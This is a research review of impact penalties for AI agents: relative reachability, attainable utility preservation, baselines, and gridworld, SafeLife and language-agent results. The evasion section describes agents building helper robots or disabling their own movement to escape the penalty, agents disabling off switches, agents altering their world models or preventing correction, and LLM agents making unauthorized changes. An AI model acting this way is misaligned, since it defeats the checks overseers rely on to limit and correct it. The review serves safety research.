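In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a similar measure from the assumption that after the current task, someone will want the agent to do another one in the same environment. An agent that breaks the vase can't later put flowers in it. Their method adds a reward for how quickly the agent could complete a randomly chosen future task, where each task is to reach some state. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, this would be the ordinary reward for reversibility.

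By itself, the added reward encourages interference, because some future tasks become impossible once the sushi is eaten. Under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, the added reward encourages interference if an agent with no task could earn more of it by departing from the baseline policy than by following it.

To avoid rewarding the agent for making future tasks easier than they would be under the baseline policy, one method adds an imagined second agent that follows that policy during the current task. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the reward arrives only when both have finished. If they need N and N′ steps, the value of the task is γ^max(N, N′), where γ is the discount factor. For example, if the baseline agent needs five steps, the real agent gains nothing by finishing in three, but loses value if its earlier actions mean it needs eight. If the baseline agent can never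 finish, the task is worth nothing regardless of what the real agent does.

When actions have predictable results, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The value of each task is then

γ^N′ − max(0, γ^N′ − γ^N)

The real agent can't affect the first term, and the second term is the agent's loss of reachability for that state. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the reward doesn't encourage interference in such environments, but the proof doesn't cover environments with random outcomes.

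### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues first compared the baselines and measures in three small grid environments, two of which were the sushi belt and the vase rescue. In the third, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever, and a slightly longer route pushes it to where the agent can move it again. Even on the longer route, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The table shows which combinations produced the desired behavior when the measure was discounted reachability or attainable utility.

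| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase rescue | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Yes | No | No |
| Inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Yes | No* | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

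(*Attainable utility with a penalty only on losses avoided offsetting in some runs, probably because training had not converged.)

The results match the arguments about baselines and irreversible changes, but only the box task tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect. An agent with no penalty already behaved well most of the time on the sushi task and almost always on the vase task, so those two tasks mainly test whether a penalty introduces new problems. Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent could never return to the start, which made the penalty constant. Krakovna and colleagues also chose each β by its true performance, which a designer could not observe.

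Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five similar tasks, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. Besides the box and the vase, the tasks involved avoiding a pacing person, leaving an off switch alone and not blocking a pallet on its way to someone. AUP agents that planned ahead with a perfect model of the environment passed all five. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests.

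Changing AUP one part at a time explained both failures. AUP failed the off-switch test when it penalized only losses, and it failed the vase test when it used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues therefore expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses their baseline and penalizes gains as well as losses. The experiment supports those two choices more than it supports measuring rewards instead of states. Still, the random rewards were surprisingly effective, and as few as five were enough.

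A model-free version of AUP failed the off-switch test. The agent has two steps to disable the switch, and the auxiliary values are calculated as if it will pursue the auxiliary reward from the next step on. With a reward of 1 per step for staying on and γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on its next move. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would make it 250.

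The future-task paper measured how often agents caused side effects. In its hardest environments, an agent collects two or three coins and can reach them sooner by pushing boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. The table gives the average number of incidents per episode.

| Added reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase in the way | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
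| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent had already lost the reversibility reward, and that reward gave it no reason to spare the boxes. The exact future-task method ran out of memory with three coins. The method could handle that environment when a neural network estimated the values, but the agent still caused about a third as many side effects as it did with no added reward.

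### Scaling up to SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. An agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns and can destroy others as it moves around. The levels have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random, and an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, learned to reduce each view of the grid to one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody designed it to reflect the patterns worth protecting.

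The side-effect score is the Wasserstein distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the arrangement that would have arisen without the agent. The table compares PPO with the attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalty to PPO without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
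| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) reduced side effects on every task, but by widely varying amounts. Turner and colleagues tuned its settings only on the first task, where it did best. They tested agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels.

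A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually wandered around and earned no reward. Because the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, it also penalized the agent for changes it hadn't made.

AUP has an advantage over such a penalty because it penalizes easily reversed changes only lightly. If an agent can reach each of two states from the other in k steps, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, attainable utility in the two states differs by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.97, the value used in SafeLife, moving a crate that the agent could put back in one step changes attainable utility by at most 3% of its maximum.

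Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave poor results in these experiments, although adding rewards had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility for most goals at once, which could explain why one auxiliary reward was enough. Raising β five-fold from its default made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

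### What these penalties need instead of a trusted policy

An impact penalty depends on what an action does, unlike a KL penalty on actions. In the earlier server example, the harmless alternative command had the higher action KL. Undiscounted relative reachability would not penalize that command, but it would penalize deleting the only backup, because the deletion makes every state with a backup unreachable. This penalty would apply even if the reference policy also deleted backups.

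An impact penalty would not keep a chatbot fluent. Printing gibberish needn't stop the chatbot from doing anything else afterward, so its impact can be zero by both measures.

A KL penalty needs only the probabilities that two policies assign to their actions, while an impact measure, according to Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023), needs a default world to compare with, a measure of which changes matter, and a model that predicts an action's effects. Exact relative reachability needs the distance between every pair of states, which is about 10¹⁸ distances for a billion states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) avoids this by learning one value function per auxiliary reward, but the values still have to reflect what the agent could do.

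Language models might supply the missing world model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write formal models of nine simple games. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and passed checks for internal consistency, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average structural match was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this score also falls when a world model divides a situation into states differently, which may be harmless. Omitting a state is a serious error when measuring reachability, because an agent incurs no penalty for losing a state that the world model leaves out.

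A more accurate model can create the opposite problem. Lindner and colleagues note that in chaotic environments, even ordinary movements eventually change the weather. An agent that could predict such changes might find that every action has a large impact, and then do nothing unless β is very small. But then it might not avoid real damage. The measure therefore needs some notion of which changes people care about, which is part of what designers hoped to avoid specifying.

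### Uses with language-model agents

No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent with relative reachability or the original form of AUP. The closest method, from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), applies when an agent chooses among possible actions. It keeps AUP's sum of absolute differences from a baseline action but replaces the auxiliary value functions with scores from other language models.

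Overman and Bayati also adjust β during use. After each step, β changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed harm, α is the harm rate the designer will accept and η is a step size. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.1, a violation (ℓ = 1) raises β by 0.09 and a harmless step (ℓ = 0) lowers it by 0.01, so β has no net change when one step in ten is a violation. They prove that the average harm rate approaches α or less, provided the baseline action is always harmless and every other action has a positive penalty.

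This was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with many chances to lie, steal or hurt people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each action on qualities such as honesty and fairness. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations. The table gives results for one game.

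| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method roughly met its targets, and at the 15% target it did not measurably reduce reward. But separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations, so the results depend on that model's judgment. The scores also measure how ethical an action looks rather than what the agent could do afterward. Because the penalty uses absolute differences, it applies even to an action that all five scorers rate above the baseline. Overman and Bayati add that controlling an average rate is a poor defense against very rare catastrophes.

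*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that can't observe everything, by comparing their expected auxiliary utility before and after an action. Limiting this change is the fourth of the agent's five ranked objectives, below obeying people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and above doing the task. Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities defers to people in a simplified shutdown game.

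*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that most work on the side effects of language-model agents tests finished systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks and listed in advance which changes were authorized for each task. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, they acted without asking for clarification 38.8% of the time. This method needs no baseline or world model, but someone has to list the authorized changes for every task.

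Waghmare and Sufi classify tools instead of tasks, assigning 536 of them to five levels, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can undo. An agent has to ask before using any tool in the top three levels. Unlike relative reachability, the levels don't depend on how many options an action removes. They do cover disclosure, so deleting a message after an outsider has read it doesn't count as undoing the disclosure. But the levels are hard to assign consistently. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, he agreed with the original level for 75 and chose a higher one for 67.

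## How can agents evade reachability and attainable-utility penalties?

An agent can evade these penalties by exploiting a badly chosen baseline, or by keeping its own measured abilities constant while something else does the damage. In gridworld experiments, agents have undone useful work, blocked other people's activities and disabled an off switch. The argument that an agent could build a helper to escape the penalty is based on constructed examples.

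### Offsetting

In the vase-rescue test, the inaction baseline led agents to put the vase back on the belt after collecting their reward. The stepwise baseline prevents this, but it also removes useful offsetting, such as closing a door the agent opened on its way out.

Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability could avoid offsetting even with the inaction baseline, if it counted only losses of reachability and did not discount them. After taking the vase off the conveyor belt, the agent can always put it back, so no state becomes permanently unreachable. The rescue therefore carries no penalty for the agent to offset, but this fix depends on the task being reversible.

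Another fix is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. This gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, and it has two other problems, according to Lindner and colleagues. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for other damage, and some tasks, such as running a factory, never reach a finished state.

One proposed alternative is to use a causal graph of the environment. The agent could then reverse the steps it took toward its goal, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of reaching the goal, such as the vase staying intact. Nobody has extended this idea to tasks without a distinct goal state.

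Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent compares a whole short plan with doing nothing over the same period. It could then open and close a door within one plan, but would have no incentive to reverse something it did months earlier, which people may now rely on. The penalty would still miss harm that appears after the plan ends.

### Interference

A starting-state baseline can make an agent interfere with other people's activities, as in the sushi test. In another experiment, Turner and colleagues replaced AUP's stepwise baseline with the starting state, and the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person. The original AUP agent let the pallet through.

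Both inaction baselines fix this, but they require a model of what would happen without the agent. In the sushi test, the researchers supplied a perfect model.

### Harm that arrives later

A one-step comparison can miss most of an action's effect, which is why model-free AUP failed the off-switch test. Inaction rollouts fixed this by comparing the futures that follow from acting and from doing nothing, after the chance to disable the switch had passed.

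The length of the rollout then matters. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step, so their penalty misses any harm that begins after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ per step. If a harm becomes irreversible k steps after the action, its contribution to the penalty is γᵏ times that of an immediate harm. At γ = 0.99, a harm 10 steps away keeps 90% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps 0.7%.

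Rollouts can also exaggerate harm. Lindner and colleagues note that an inaction rollout simulates the agent taking one action and then doing nothing. If that action is a jump, the simulated agent cannot prepare to land, so the real agent is penalized for a fall it would have avoided. They propose simulating the agent's actual policy after the action.

### Counting losses or counting all changes

A penalty that counts only losses leaves the agent free to gain power, for example by avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues observed this in an off-switch test with the inaction baseline. With both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted all changes. The table combines these results with theirs on the vase rescue and the box.

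| Measure, with the inaction baseline | Doesn't put the vase back | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't trap the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, losses only, discounted | No | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, all changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the variants with this baseline passed all three tests. Counting all changes discourages the agent from disabling the off switch, but it penalizes the vase rescue itself, which restores the incentive to offset the rescue. AUP avoided this conflict by counting all changes relative to the stepwise baseline.

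Penalizing absolute changes discourages good changes as strongly as harmful ones of the same size. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing another job. People would welcome this, but the penalty discourages it. A designer could exempt good changes only by specifying which changes are good.

### Building a helper

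Relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both measure what the agent itself could do. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent could exploit this by building a second robot.

In one gridworld, the agent earns a reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty uses the stepwise baseline and one auxiliary reward, worth 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. Parts for a second robot lie beside the agent. If the red button is two moves away and the discount factor is 0.9, the attainable utility is 0.9² = 0.81.

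| Agent's action | Attainable utility afterward | After doing nothing instead | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step toward the red button | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Step away from it | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Attach a part to the helper | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Switch the helper on | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

The agent programs the helper to wait two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. Switching the helper on doesn't change the penalty, because the agent could still reach the red button before the helper moved. From then on the agent does nothing, which is also the baseline action, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does.

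If the red button were farther away, the helper would need a more elaborate program. If the agent headed for the red button, the helper could help or hinder it just enough to keep the attainable utility at 0.81. Once it was clear that the agent would not head there, the helper could act freely.

Inaction rollouts make it harder to evade the penalty through a helper. The rollout simulates an idle agent, and the real agent is idle too, so the helper can't behave well in the simulation and badly in reality. If the rollout used some other policy, the helper could preserve the agent's abilities only while the agent followed that policy. The real agent would immediately do nothing instead, and the helper would then be free to stop preserving those abilities.

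#### The same trick with an inaction baseline

Armstrong's second case uses the inaction baseline and a penalty on gains. The agent starts eight moves from the red button and incurs a penalty whenever it comes closer. The direct route to the blue button takes nine moves but passes near the red one. A winding corridor avoids the penalty but takes 28 moves.

A helper can take the direct route while the agent stays where it is. At a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is worth 0.05 through the corridor and 0.23 with a helper that takes five turns to build. Building the helper is better than using the corridor as long as construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

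The helper still must not step on the red button, since the agent could then earn the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The agent must also give up control of the helper. If it could order the helper onto the button, its attainable utility would jump as the helper walked past, because giving that order would be one of the agent's own options. The penalty is therefore weaker than intended, because it restricts pressing the button rather than being able to press it.

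Penalties on losses are harder to evade with this baseline. If the agent had to give its own legs to the helper, it could no longer reach the red button and would incur the penalty. Armstrong concludes that a helper lets an agent become stronger than the penalty was meant to allow, but not weaker. Relative reachability therefore still works, while attainable utility mostly fails. Under a penalty on all changes, an agent would have to satisfy both restrictions, which Armstrong compares to carrying little cash but having a bank card.

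Naiff and Goel are less confident about relative reachability. A powerful enough agent would have so many more actions available that it could cause great damage and still be able to reach nearly every state. They add that an agent might persuade a person to act for it instead of building anything.

#### Self-restriction

The agent can also do this without a helper. Armstrong argues more generally that the penalty depends on the agent's possible future actions, so the agent can lower it by restricting those actions. In the corridor example, the agent could disable its own ability to turn and then walk straight past the red button. It would be unable to reach the button, so its attainable utility would not rise.

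Armstrong worked out these programs by hand. Turner and Krakovna's gridworlds contained no parts for a second robot and no way for an agent to disable its own movements, so they did not test whether a trained agent would find such a plan. (A software agent that can launch other agents already has the parts.)

### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, who led the work on AUP, replied by changing the auxiliary reward. An agent gains power in order to earn more of its own reward, he argued, so the penalty should measure its ability to earn that reward. A helper that held this ability down would defeat the agent's purpose in building it. His revised penalty is

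β · max(0, V(after the action) − V(after doing nothing)) / (V(now) − Q(now, no-op))

Here V is the most reward the agent could earn from a state, and Q is the most it could earn if it first did nothing for one step. The penalty counts only gains, so the agent isn't penalized for choosing a modest plan over a better one.

Armstrong found a way around this version too. If the agent can finish building a helper in N turns, it can program the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if finished on time, and to start work immediately if finished a turn late. Building and pausing then lead to the same expected reward at every turn, so building never counts as a gain. Once the helper is running, the agent again does nothing and incurs no penalty. Turner agreed that the underlying problem was that the agent could restrict its own future actions.

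Krakovna objected that the revised penalty no longer protects against ordinary side effects. If an agent is rewarded for designing new viruses, it is penalized for reading a biology textbook, because reading makes it better at its task. Letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic may not improve its ability, so it may incur no penalty for that. Turner accepted that the revision was unsuitable for tasks like SafeLife. He intended it for superintelligent agents, because he conjectured that their catastrophes come mainly from seeking power. The pandemic example is a reason to doubt that conjecture.

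The revision has little experimental support. It was tested in the off-switch gridworld, which contained no helper. There, an agent using the revision left the switch alone when β was above 0.125, whereas an agent using the original model-free version needed a β above 1.

### What counts as doing nothing?

The stepwise baseline works badly when inaction is dangerous, as when an agent steers a car. Lindner and colleagues note that starting the baseline earlier may not help, because if an agent takes over a moving car from a person, the car also crashes under the inaction baseline.

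Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, which experts might have to design separately for each task. In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, even if the outcome is bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for events it didn't cause. A single baseline can serve both purposes only where doing nothing is safe.

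### Setting the size of the penalty

AUP divides the change in attainable utility by the amount attainable after doing nothing. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so every attainable utility falls to zero and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. With a penalty weight of β, the agent's net reward for finishing is 1 − β, so it never finishes when β exceeds 1. The model-free agent left the off switch alone only in this range, where it had no net reward to gain by staying on to reach the goal.

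The same division weakens the penalty as an agent becomes more capable. A gain of 0.05 in attainable utility is penalized by 0.10β if the agent starts at 0.5, but only by 0.056β if it starts at 0.9. Turner argued that the gain from 0.9 is probably more dangerous, because an agent that has used up the easy improvements needs far more resources to improve further. For this reason, his revised penalty divides by the cost of inaction.

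Designers could start with a very large β and lower it until the agent does something useful. This seemed to work in Turner and colleagues' box-pushing task. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be too narrow to find this way. For example, if an agent is both useful and safe only for β between 0.26 and 0.29, a designer who lowers β in steps of 0.05 goes from 0.30, where the agent does nothing, to 0.25, where it does harm. Naiff and Goel add that the designer might not notice the harm, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't.

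### When the measure leaves out what people value

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions are equally productive, but one releases 10 kilograms of oxygen and the other 1 kilogram of poison. At any positive penalty weight β, the system scores higher by releasing the poison, because the deviation measure records how much changed but not whether the change was harmful.

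Naiff and Goel retell a more extreme example from Armstrong, in which an agent's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, this is a larger change than the death of everyone alive. Describing the world by large objects instead of atoms therefore doesn't identify the changes that matter.

An alternative penalty compares billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with their values under the baseline. It measures the world instead of the agent's abilities, so with an inaction baseline it would also count changes made by a helper. With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, however, an idle agent still incurs no penalty. The designer also has to choose the features, and their values come from the agent's own model of the world. Naiff and Goel worry that an agent could alter this model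 to predict a low impact.

Human judgment could supply some of what these penalties miss. Naiff and Goel suggest training a classifier on people's ratings of impact, though an agent might learn to exploit the classifier's errors. Lindner and colleagues suggest having the agent ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is large. They also propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's actions and under the baseline, rather than comparing two specific futures. Random disturbances such as the weather would affect both distributions, so a divergence between them would depend less on chaotic details. As of 2021, they knew of no implementation.

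### Side effects as a problem of late instructions

Many of these design choices lack a theory to settle them. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, offer a partial one. They model an agent that doesn't know its true reward at first. At each step there is a probability p that a person reveals it, and the agent pursues it as well as possible from then on. Until that happens, the agent should maximize

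average R(s) − p/(1 − p) · [average V(baseline state) − average V(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The averages run over all the rewards the person might have in mind, and V is the most that the agent could earn under each. The formula gives β a meaning, the odds of a correction at each step. If the agent expects a correction after ten steps, p is 0.1 and the weight is 0.11. If it expects one after two steps, the weight is 1.

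The formula doesn't determine the other choices. The agent can't affect the baseline term, so changing the baseline doesn't change the best policy. The formula rewards gains in attainable utility, whereas AUP penalizes them. Turner and colleagues call the choice of baseline and of how to count changes "more of an art than a science".

One experiment tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in two gridworlds with 1,000 random rewards, revealing the true reward at step 10. In the box task, AUP scored higher than an ordinary agent on 78% of the rewards. In a task where the agent should avoid bumping into a person, AUP scored higher on 49%, with a median difference of about zero. AUP's advantage was large when the true reward penalized the collision. Bumping into someone apparently does little to reduce an agent's options under most random rewards, so preserving options doesn't fully capture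 why people object to such collisions. A variant that penalized gains in attainable utility and rewarded losses behaved the same as AUP, so these tasks can't be used to determine which way of counting changes is better.

Another assumption of the model is that the correction arrives whatever the agent does. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes its own options in a world shared with people might prevent them from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it easily.
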